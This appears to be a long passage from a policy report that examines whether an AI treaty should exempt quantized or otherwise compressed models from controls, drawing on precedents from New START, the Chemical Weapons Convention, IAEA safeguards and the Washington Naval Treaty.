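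Evidence on the largest models people run at home is mostly anecdotal. The practitioner Ahmad Osman said in an AI Engineer conference talk that a gaming card on which he once ran Llama 2 now runs 27-billion-weight models that outperform Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3. In a talk at the 2026 AI Engineer World's Fair, he predicted that by late 2027 a single 32-gigabyte card would run a model as good as GLM-5.2, one of the leading open models of 2026. He expects this to be a future, more efficient model, because GLM-5.2's own weights wouldn't fit on the card. A desktop computer with 512 gigabytes available to its graphics processor could hold a 700-billion-weight model at four bits per weight, with room for long documents.

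Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are also fairly close behind the leading closed models. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026, when the newer GLM-5.3 was the best open model. CAISI, the American government's center for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but behind the leading American models.

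The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that these open models are also much cheaper to run than the closed systems they match, and that AISI warns defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. An open model that matches a closed one may still be too large for a home computer. The AISI comparison shows how soon the weights become public, but anyone who wants to use them still needs hardware that can run them.

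Most of the abilities now reaching cheap hardware get there because developers keep training better small models. If a treaty restricted such training, abilities would spread more slowly, and compression would become one of the main ways to move existing ones onto smaller machines. Today's lag of 6 to 12 months is therefore a poor guide to how fast abilities would spread under a treaty, but it does show how many people could use them once they fit on cheap hardware.

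### Keeping the original's legal status

The simplest remedy is for a compressed model to inherit the original's legal status. If the original may run only in monitored facilities, the same restriction applies to its four-bit version, even though that version fits on six chips.

Pistillo and Villalobos make a similar proposal for models that learn from other models. A developer could train a powerful teacher, keep it secret and release only a distilled student whose own training compute is below the legal threshold. They suggest that regulators could either regulate the student whenever its teacher was above the threshold, or use a threshold ten times lower for such students, since learning from another model can cut the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten.

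Only the first of these would work for quantization, which takes so little compute that it would fall far below the threshold even if a regulator lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 10^20. The argument for inheritance is also stronger for quantization than for distillation, because a four-bit copy usually keeps nearly all of the original's abilities, while a distilled model may learn only some of its teacher's.

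Pistillo and Villalobos mention compression itself only as a subject for further research, in a list of techniques that can enhance a trained model's capabilities. Their other proposals cover operations that a safe harbor would leave out:

- They would count fine-tuning compute toward the threshold once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. They calculate that a 14.4 percent increase in training compute improves a model's prediction error by about 2 percent, which is roughly the smallest improvement that stands out from random variation.
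- For model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained weights to a finished model and trains the result, they would lower the threshold by up to a factor of five, because the technique can save 20 to 76 percent of the compute.

The 15 percent rule would be stricter for pruning than the EU's one-third criterion. If someone removes half of a model's weights and retrains the rest, the retraining would count once it used more than 30 percent as much text as the original training, compared with two-thirds under the European Commission's guidelines. But both would miss short retraining runs that teach a model something dangerous.

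Inherited status should apply automatically, without a register of every copy. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organizations with models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and fewer than 40 with models above 10^24. A regulator could keep track of that many organizations, but Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. An official list of controlled originals and a rule that every derivative has the same status as its original would need far less paperwork than a file on each copy.

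The rule can also be too strict. A model that has lost nine-tenths of its weights may be harmless, and its owner should be able to ask regulators to release it from the controls. The owner would have to prove that the dangerous abilities are gone and do not return after a short round of fine-tuning.

A bigger limitation is that a derivative can inherit only controls that already exist. The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts training, chips and research, but places almost no restrictions on running or possessing a finished model. Under that draft, inherited status alone would not keep the 700-billion-weight model in a monitored facility. The draft would first need a rule on where the original may run. That rule would be hard to enforce on a compressed copy, because inspectors may never learn that it is running on six chips in an office.

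### Limits on memory, cost, transfer and capability

A treaty could also withhold the exemption if compression made a model too easy to run. For example, a listed operation might qualify only if the derivative still needed more than 1,280 gigabytes. An inspector could check this quickly from the number of weights and their precision. (File size alone would not do, because an operator could pad the file with useless data.)

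This condition would miss every model already below the limit. At 16 bits, that includes any model with fewer than 640 billion weights. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking at four bits and about 594 gigabytes, so it never had a public version large enough for the condition to apply. Lowering the limit on clusters would not help much either. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100s as a possible lower limit, which would allow 640 gigabytes, enough for Kimi K2 Thinking or the four-bit version of the 700-billion-weight model. They also expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find.

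A condition on running cost would address the budget problem. The evaluator would compare how often each model succeeds for, say, $100 of computing time. But engineers compress models mainly to make them cheaper to run, so nearly every useful derivative would fail. The evaluator would also have to decide whose prices to use, and the result could change when electricity or chip prices did. A comparison at a fixed budget makes more sense as a warning for a few dangerous skills, where an attacker could try many times and easily recognize a success.

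Limits on transfer are more promising for models whose weights are still secret. A company could compress its model and run the smaller version in its monitored data center, but would need permission to move that version elsewhere. The company would keep most of the savings, and nobody else would gain access to the weights.

This would make it more important to guard the compressed file, because it is easier to steal. Suppose a data center's security system lets no more than 100 gigabytes leave per day. A thief would need 14 days to copy the 1,400-gigabyte original, but only three and a half days to copy the four-bit version. The company would have to lower the limit to 25 gigabytes per day to keep the same protection.

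Finally, the safe harbor could exclude models above a certain capability level, so that operators would need approval to compress them. Scher and colleagues would prefer to base their training limits on capability, but say nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. Compression doesn't have this problem because evaluators can test the existing reference model before anyone decides whether to allow a smaller version.

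Requiring approval for every compression of an advanced model would still be wasteful. If a company compresses a secret model and keeps it in a monitored facility, the risk is mostly that the company can run more copies there, which inspectors can see. Approval seems worthwhile when the company wants to move the compressed model to less secure hardware or give the weights to somebody else. So a transfer limit that applies only above a chosen capability level would probably do more good, with less burden, than a general limit on derivative size.

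### Anyone with the weights can compress them

All these conditions assume that the law can influence who compresses a model, but anyone who holds the weights can quantize them with little time and equipment. A single H100 running at the speed Scher and colleagues assume could do the arithmetic for a calibrated quantization of the 700-billion-weight model in about 25 minutes. Real software is less efficient and has to read and write the files, so a few hours is a more cautious estimate. The chip doesn't have to hold the whole model, since most methods process one layer at a time. Plain rounding doesn't need an AI chip.

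A ban on compression would therefore do little to stop someone who already has the 16-bit weights. If a company publishes those weights, or fails to protect them from theft, it has in effect released the four-bit version as well. Who can run the model depends mainly on whether the weights get out, so regulators should judge a proposed release by the cheapest hardware that could run a compressed copy.

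A ban might still inconvenience the many people who can download and run a ready-made file but would not know how to quantize a model themselves. That inconvenience would end once one skilled person shared a compressed copy, which would probably happen quickly for a popular model. It might take longer for an obscure model, or one that only a few organizations hold.

Compression also has benefits that an overly strict treaty would give up. If five chips could do the work of 18 at the same speed, they would use about 70 percent less electricity. The saving is usually smaller, because the 18 chips can also serve more users at once, but a company running a popular model could still save a lot. Smaller models let a hospital keep patients' records on its own computers, or a university run a model it could not otherwise afford. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis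 finds* (2026) lists easier collaboration and the freedom to adapt a model among the advantages of open weights. It also notes that users can remove the safeguards. Compression extends both the advantages and this risk to people with cheaper machines.

These benefits could matter more under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. It restricts the design of more efficient AI chips, partly because a data center that uses less electricity is easier to hide, and lets the Executive Council limit how many chips the world makes each year. If chips were limited, compression would be one of the few remaining ways to give more people access to existing models. The drafters' notes list better inference algorithms among the advances that research limits would need to cover, so the treaty might restrict work on new compression methods while leaving engineers free to use the old ones.

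The case for restricting compression is therefore strongest for a dangerous model whose weights only a few organizations hold. For a model that anyone can already download, restrictions would mainly burden people who obey the law.

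## What do arms-control treaties show about exempting conversions?

Arms-control negotiators have faced a version of this problem for a century. A treaty limits or bans an object, such as a missile launcher or a chemical plant, and the owner wants to alter it and keep using it for something the treaty allows. Negotiators then have to decide what counts as a conversion, how the other side can check it, and what happens if the owner reverses it.

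Writers on AI governance already draw on arms control, but for broader points. Scher and colleagues discuss precedents alongside their draft agreement, and argue that governments impose strict rules on the nuclear industry for risks hundreds of times less likely than the one they fear from AI. Scher and Thiergart note that effective verification has helped bring about past international agreements. Neither comparison concerns exempt conversions. Parallels between a quantized model and a converted submarine, factory or batch of uranium go beyond what these writers claim, so their strength depends on the details of each case.

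### Submarine tubes and bombers under New START

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia was in force from 2011 to February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in use. A launcher is the silo, vehicle or submarine tube that fires a missile. A launcher or nuclear bomber counted toward the limits until its owner eliminated or converted it.

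The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, written for the US Congress, describes the procedures as far less demanding than those in the original START treaty of 1991:

| Weapon | START (1991) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine launch tubes | Cut the missile section out of the submarine, or remove the tubes with the hull around them and cut each tube in two | Remove the hatches, their covers and any gas generators (which push the missile out); the tubes can stay |
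| Missile silos | Dig out to 8 meters or blow up to 6 meters | The same, or fill with rubble and earth, or use a method the owner develops |
| Bombers to be scrapped | Cut off the tail, separate the wings and cut the rest of the fuselage in two | Cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two |
| Bombers to be kept for non-nuclear use | Modify all weapons bays and the external attachments | Modify the bays and attachments, or the launcher assemblies, or use a method the owner develops |

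The two presidents had agreed in 2009 to make the rules simpler and, where appropriate, cheaper. According to the Congressional Research Service, both governments were also much less worried about evasion than their predecessors had been in the 1980s.

The treaty's Protocol required a conversion to make the launcher or bomber incapable of nuclear use, in a way the other side could confirm. If a procedure was ambiguous, the owner had to demonstrate it. But the other side had no right to reject a procedure the owner had developed, and the Protocol didn't specify what would happen if the demonstration was unconvincing.

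The United States converted four of the 24 tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, 56 in all, and 41 of its B-52H bombers. By most accounts, the Navy removed the tubes' gas generators and bolted their hatches shut. In February 2018 the United States declared 800 launchers and bombers, the treaty's limit. The total would have been 897 if the 97 converted tubes and bombers had still counted.

Russia objected the same month. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, reports that the Russian Foreign Ministry said it "could not confirm" that the converted weapons were incapable of nuclear use. In August, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said Russia could not verify that the changes were irreversible, according to Interfax (2018). When the ministry responded in October to the American claim to have reached the treaty's limits, it said "We cannot verify that", TASS (2018)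 reported.

The United States replied that it had followed rules Russia had agreed to. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks nuclear arsenals, points out that the treaty does not require conversions to be irreversible. American officials could add that Russia was free to inspect the submarines while the treaty lasted.

The American reading fits the text better on irreversibility. A tube without a gas generator can't launch a missile, even if a shipyard could refit it later. Russia had a stronger case on confirmation, because a right to confirm the result is of little use if inspectors look at the tube and remain unconvinced. The two sides could have compromised by treating the tubes as empty launchers, which counted toward the limit of 800 but not the one of 700. That would have forced the United States to give up 56 other launchers or bombers.

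Russian estimates of what was at stake varied a lot. In August 2018 Ryabkov said the converted weapons could carry up to 2,000 warheads. Six months later, as MPR News (2019) reported, he put the worst case at 1,286. A rough calculation with eight warheads per Trident missile and 20 cruise missiles per bomber, the loads that the Congressional Research Service gives in describing the older treaty, comes close to the second figure:

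56 × 8 + 41 × 20 = 1,268

But New START counted each nuclear bomber as carrying one warhead, however many it could hold. By that rule, the converted weapons would have added at most 489 warheads (56 × 8 + 41). The bomber rule accounts for most of the difference between the two totals.

The countries extended the treaty in 2021 without settling the dispute. Russia raised it again in February 2023 in its *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023), accusing the United States of wrongly excluding more than 100 weapons from the count, including some it had merely renamed (apparently four training silos). Later that month Russia announced it was suspending the treaty.

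By then nobody was inspecting the converted submarines. According to the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), Russia had refused since 2022 to host inspections or convene the commission that handled disputes about conversion. It also stopped sending notifications, including those about its own conversions, and the United States began withholding its notifications in June 2023. Russia said American restrictions obstructed its inspections in the United States. Whoever was at fault, the argument that Russia could inspect the submarines itself was no longer very reassuring.

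The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* reports that President Putin had proposed keeping to its main provisions for another year, and that President Trump did not formally respond. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described the two countries as living without arms control. The two governments never agreed on whether the 97 converted weapons counted toward the limit of 800, and the question stopped mattering legally when the limit ended.

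The United States had worried about Russian conversions too. When the Senate approved the treaty in 2010, it required the administration to certify each year that conversion procedures had created no ambiguities that could defeat the treaty's purpose. If there were any, the administration had to list the Russian procedures that remained ambiguous and explain what it had done about them.

### Former chemical weapons plants

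The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to destroy their chemical weapons and the plants that made them. Under Article V, a government may ask to convert a plant to peaceful work, such as making medicines, in "exceptional cases of compelling need". The members as a whole decide, on the recommendation of a smaller Executive Council, and can attach conditions.

A converted plant must be no easier to turn into a weapons plant than any other peaceful plant that doesn't handle chemicals on Schedule 1, the convention's list of the most dangerous agents and precursors. Hardly any chemical plant could pass if conversion had to be irreversible, since engineers can always install new equipment. Under the comparative test, a former weapons plant that still had its nerve-agent reactors and special ventilation would fail because it had kept an advantage over other plants,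 while one with ordinary equipment could pass.

For ten years after the convention's Director-General certifies a conversion, inspectors may enter the plant at any time, see all equipment and take samples. After the ten years, the Executive Council decides what further checks are needed.

Fourteen countries declared 97 production plants. They destroyed 74 and converted 23, so almost a quarter went through the "exceptional" route of conversion. The convention required members to finish conversions within six years of its entry into force. Libya joined only in 2004, after that deadline, and wanted to convert its plant at Rabta to make pharmaceuticals, so the members changed the annex to let late joiners convert plants too.

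No converted plant is publicly known to have gone back to making weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention's worst failures involved activity outside the declared plants. Syria joined in 2013, and inspectors spent years questioning gaps in its declaration. Investigators later concluded that its forces had used sarin and chlorine after it joined. Even careful conversion rules can't help with an undeclared plant or model.

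### Small amounts of nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called safeguards to verify that countries without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Its standard agreement, INFCIRC/153, has separate rules for exempting material from safeguards and for ending them.

At a government's request, the IAEA must exempt small quantities, up to a national total of one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium at any time. (Enriched uranium contains more than the natural share of uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction.) The kilogram is weighted by how useful the material is. For uranium enriched to at least 20 percent, the formula is:

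counted weight = actual weight × enrichment

Below 20 percent it is:

counted weight = actual weight × 5 × enrichment²

So 2 kilograms at 40 percent count as 0.8 kilograms, and 8 kilograms at 10 percent count as 0.4. A country could exempt either batch but not both, because together they count as 1.2. The two formulas give the same answer at exactly 20 percent, so an owner gains nothing by changing the enrichment slightly to cross that threshold. Natural uranium, depleted uranium (what is left after enrichment) and thorium have separate limits, and some uses, such as gram quantities in measuring instruments, have separate exemptions.

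Safeguards end altogether only when the IAEA determines that the material has been used up, is too diluted for any relevant nuclear use, or has become "practicably irrecoverable". The last condition depends on how much effort recovery would take, so the IAEA can stop checking uranium in a glaze or an alloy if nobody could realistically recover useful amounts, even if chemists could in theory recover traces.

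Exempted material also has to come back under safeguards if its owner wants to process or store it together with safeguarded material. Otherwise a country could move exempt uranium into a plant and confuse the accounts for all the material there.

Iran showed how an exemption can go wrong. In November 2003 the IAEA reported that Iranian scientists had made pellets from depleted uranium exempted in 1978, irradiated them in a research reactor, and separated a small amount of plutonium. Iran hadn't declared the experiments, which took place between 1988 and 1992. The exemption looked harmless because depleted uranium is of little use for a bomb, but a reactor turns some of it into plutonium. Countries that accept the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement the IAEA introduced in 1997, must report the quantities, uses and locations of small amounts they have exempted.

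These agreements also cover conversions that don't lead to an exemption. When a factory turns uranium oxide into metal, the uranium stays under safeguards and the operator records the change in chemical form. This is the closest precedent for a safe harbor in which a converted model inherits the original's status.

### Turning warheads into fuel

In the clearest successful conversion, under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. Russia delivered the last shipment in 2013.

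Weapons uranium is about 90 percent uranium-235, while reactor fuel is around 4 to 5 percent. Russian plants mixed the weapons uranium with uranium enriched to about 1.5 percent. If x is the number of kilograms needed to dilute one kilogram of weapons uranium to 4.4 percent, then:

0.90 + 0.015x = 0.044 × (1 + x)

x ≈ 29.5

Diluting each kilogram of weapons uranium produced about 30 kilograms of fuel. American instruments on the pipes measured the flow and enrichment of the weapons uranium, the diluting uranium and the mixture. Correct readings showed that the conversion had happened.

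Dilution can also be reversed. A country with an enrichment plant could concentrate the fuel again with only about a fifth to a third of the work needed to start from natural uranium, depending on how much uranium-235 it was willing to waste. But it would need the plant, months of operation and a large quantity of fuel, all of which inspectors know how to look for. The fuel had also gone to American power companies.

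Disputes over payment interrupted the program's deliveries in the late 1990s. American monitors also couldn't watch Russian workers take the warheads apart, so they couldn't confirm directly where the uranium came from. This gap was less serious because diluting a kilogram of 90 percent uranium leaves one kilogram less for weapons, whether the uranium came from a warhead or a storeroom.

### Battlecruisers that became aircraft carriers

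A conversion can pass every test in a treaty and still produce a better weapon. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy to limit their fleets and scrap many large warships. Some of these ships were still under construction, and scrapping them would have wasted a lot of money. Article IX therefore let each country turn two of them into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, although the normal limit for a carrier was 27,000.

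The United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. It then claimed another 3,000 tons for each under a clause meant for protecting existing ships against aircraft and submarines, bringing each to about 36,000 tons. Japan converted the battlecruiser *Akagi* and the battleship *Kaga*, which replaced a second battlecruiser wrecked in the 1923 earthquake.

Navies in 1922 judged a large warship mainly by its guns. The Americans had designed *Lexington* to carry eight 16-inch guns but finished it as a carrier with eight 8-inch guns, so it would easily have passed a non-increase test based on gunnery. In 1941 *Akagi* and *Kaga* were among the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor.

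The negotiators knew that the converted ships would be carriers, and they capped each country's total carrier tonnage. But they set those caps before anyone knew how much damage carrier aircraft could do. A safe harbor has the same weakness if regulators never update its list of dangerous capabilities. Regulators should keep a working copy of each reference model so they can run new tests on it and its derivatives as they discover new dangers.

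### Explosions for peaceful purposes

For decades, treaties classed some nuclear explosions as peaceful, on the idea that engineers could use them to dig canals or release natural gas. Article V of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty promised countries without nuclear weapons a share of the benefits. The United States carried out 27 such tests and the Soviet Union more than 120.

A nuclear explosive that can dig a canal can also destroy a city, so the exemption depended entirely on the owner's purpose. In 1974 India exploded a device that it described as peaceful, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The test showed that India could build a bomb, whatever its government intended.

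The United States and the Soviet Union partly recognized the problem. A 1974 treaty limited their underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. A companion treaty in 1976 applied the same limit to individual peaceful explosions, because otherwise either country could have tested a larger weapon by calling it an excavation.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapons tests, so it has no exemption for peaceful explosions. China had wanted one and dropped its demand only near the end of the talks, in return for a clause that lets a later conference reconsider. That conference would have to agree by consensus, and any amendment would have to rule out military benefits. The treaty hasn't entered into force because several countries that must ratify it haven't done so.

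An AI agreement would repeat the mistake if it exempted changes made "for efficiency" or "to recover lost quality", because an owner could describe almost any training run that way. An inspector can check whether the owner rounded each weight to the nearest permitted value, but can't verify the owner's purpose.

### Applying the tests to a quantized model

In the successful cases, inspectors can measure the conversion's endpoint and come back later, reversing the conversion takes substantial effort, and controls apply again if the owner does something new with the converted object. A quantized model meets some of these conditions well and others badly.

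Rounding a model's weights to four bits has a measurable endpoint, and if the rounding is plain, both governments can repeat it and get the same file. That is far better evidence than Russia had about the converted submarine tubes. However, diluting uranium from 90 percent enrichment to 4.4 percent makes it useless in a bomb, while four-bit rounding usually leaves a model's abilities almost intact. The bit count can therefore show that the operator followed the procedure, but it is no reason to lift controls from the model.

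Compression can be easy to reverse. An operator who has kept the original model can load it again. Someone who has only the compressed version can't work out the exact original, because rounding from 16 bits to four discards three-quarters of the data, but they may still recover most of any lost ability with a little training.

The test in the Chemical Weapons Convention would help when an owner asks regulators to release a heavily pruned model from controls. Regulators could ask whether the pruned model is easier to turn into a dangerous model than an ordinary permitted model with similar scores. Suppose both score 60 on a test of some dangerous skill, and regulators consider 80 too high. If the ordinary model needs 10^23 FLOP of training to reach 80 and the pruned one needs only 10^20, the pruned model has kept a thousandfold advantage and should stay under controls. Regulators would have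 to estimate both figures by experiment, and a developer might find a method that needs less compute than the ones they tried.

While the derivative stays in a monitored data center, inspectors could return at short notice and compare the running model with the certified file. New START had a similar rule for four submarines that the United States had converted to carry conventional cruise missiles. Russian inspectors visiting a submarine base could re-examine any of the four that was there, up to six times in total over the life of the treaty and at most twice for any one submarine. Once the owner publishes the weights, however, inspectors no longer have a known site where they can check every copy.

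An agreement should also allow for the possibility that inspections stop, as they did under New START. Conversions let the United States keep 97 other launchers and bombers within the limit, so it could exceed the limit quickly if it later refitted the converted ones. A safe harbor with inherited status gives the operator no such credit. If inspections end after a company has quantized a controlled model, the company has the original and a smaller copy. The copy still matters because it is easier to hide and needs less computing power to run, but quantization hasn't let the company keep any additional model. The danger of a dispute like the one over New START arises when compressing a model releases it from controls.

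A rule for reapplying controls is easy to write. A certificate that lapses on further training could also lapse when someone combines the derivative's weights with another model's, just as safeguards return when exempt uranium joins safeguarded material. Iran's depleted uranium shows why the rule should cover every later use that could create something dangerous, including uses that look harmless when regulators grant the exemption. Enforcing the rule is harder, because inspectors have to know where the derivative is and what its owner is doing with it.

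The IAEA's one-kilogram limit also applies to a country's total, so a government can't get around it by splitting its requests. An AI agreement that exempted small amounts of retraining would need to limit the total too. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, training runs below 10^22 FLOP don't need approval, and runs above 10^24 FLOP are banned. A hundred runs just under the lower threshold would add up to nearly 10^24 FLOP.

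These tests help little unless someone has the authority to apply them. Under New START, the owner chose the procedure, and the other side could only complain to a commission in which both governments had to agree. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention approved each converted plant, and the IAEA decides when material is irrecoverable. Approving every four-bit file individually would be too slow. It would be more practical for the parties to approve each procedure once, after a demonstration, and then let anyone use it. They could also agree in advance that a derivative stays under controls while a dispute about it is unresolved. Otherwise, disputes under the draft by Scher and colleagues might deadlock as they did under New START, since the United States and China can each block decisions on exemptions.

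### Where the comparison breaks down

Converting a weapon normally uses it up. When the Navy disables a launch tube, it has one fewer working tube, and when Russia dilutes a kilogram of weapons uranium, that kilogram is no longer weapons-grade. Quantizing a model creates a second file and leaves the first untouched. A treaty could require the operator to delete the original, and an inspector could watch it happen, but no inspection can prove that there isn't another copy. So a treaty can't treat compression as disarmament, even if the compressed model is much less capable.

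Copying also undermines the kind of accounting that nuclear safeguards depend on. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 40 and ships 60, it should have 80 left. If inspectors find 77, they have to look for the missing three. This works because uranium can't be copied. At 5 gigabytes per second, someone can copy a 500-gigabyte model in 100 seconds, and the original file is unchanged. New START counted launchers and bombers one by one, but a count of a model's copies could be out of date within minutes.

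Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium in AI because they can't be copied like software. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized, and frontier development needs thousands of them. Scher and Thiergart likewise prefer to track chips through a narrow supply chain. But compression makes tracking chips less effective, because a few untracked chips matter more once a dangerous model fits on them.

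Capability also has no single measure like uranium enrichment. Two laboratories that measure the same uranium should get nearly the same percentage, and that percentage bears directly on whether the uranium can fuel a bomb. A model has many abilities, and its scores depend partly on how evaluators run the tests. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluation as in its early stages. Even if two governments agreed on every score, they might disagree about whether a two-point gain in chemistry matters more than a five-point loss in programming.

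Arms-control negotiators have sometimes agreed to count weapons in artificial units. New START counted a bomber as one warhead even if it could carry 20 nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service calls the number arbitrary but explains that negotiators needed one because neither side kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so inspectors would have found none to count. Both sides accepted the rule because it was simple and they could check it. Governments could likewise agree on a fixed set of tests and a margin without believing that the result captures everything a model can do. But a government that comes to distrust the other side can quickly go back to counting worst-case capacity, as Ryabkov's estimate of 1,286 warheads shows. A dispute over a compressed model would be harder to limit, because there is no physical maximum like the number of missiles that fit under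 a wing.
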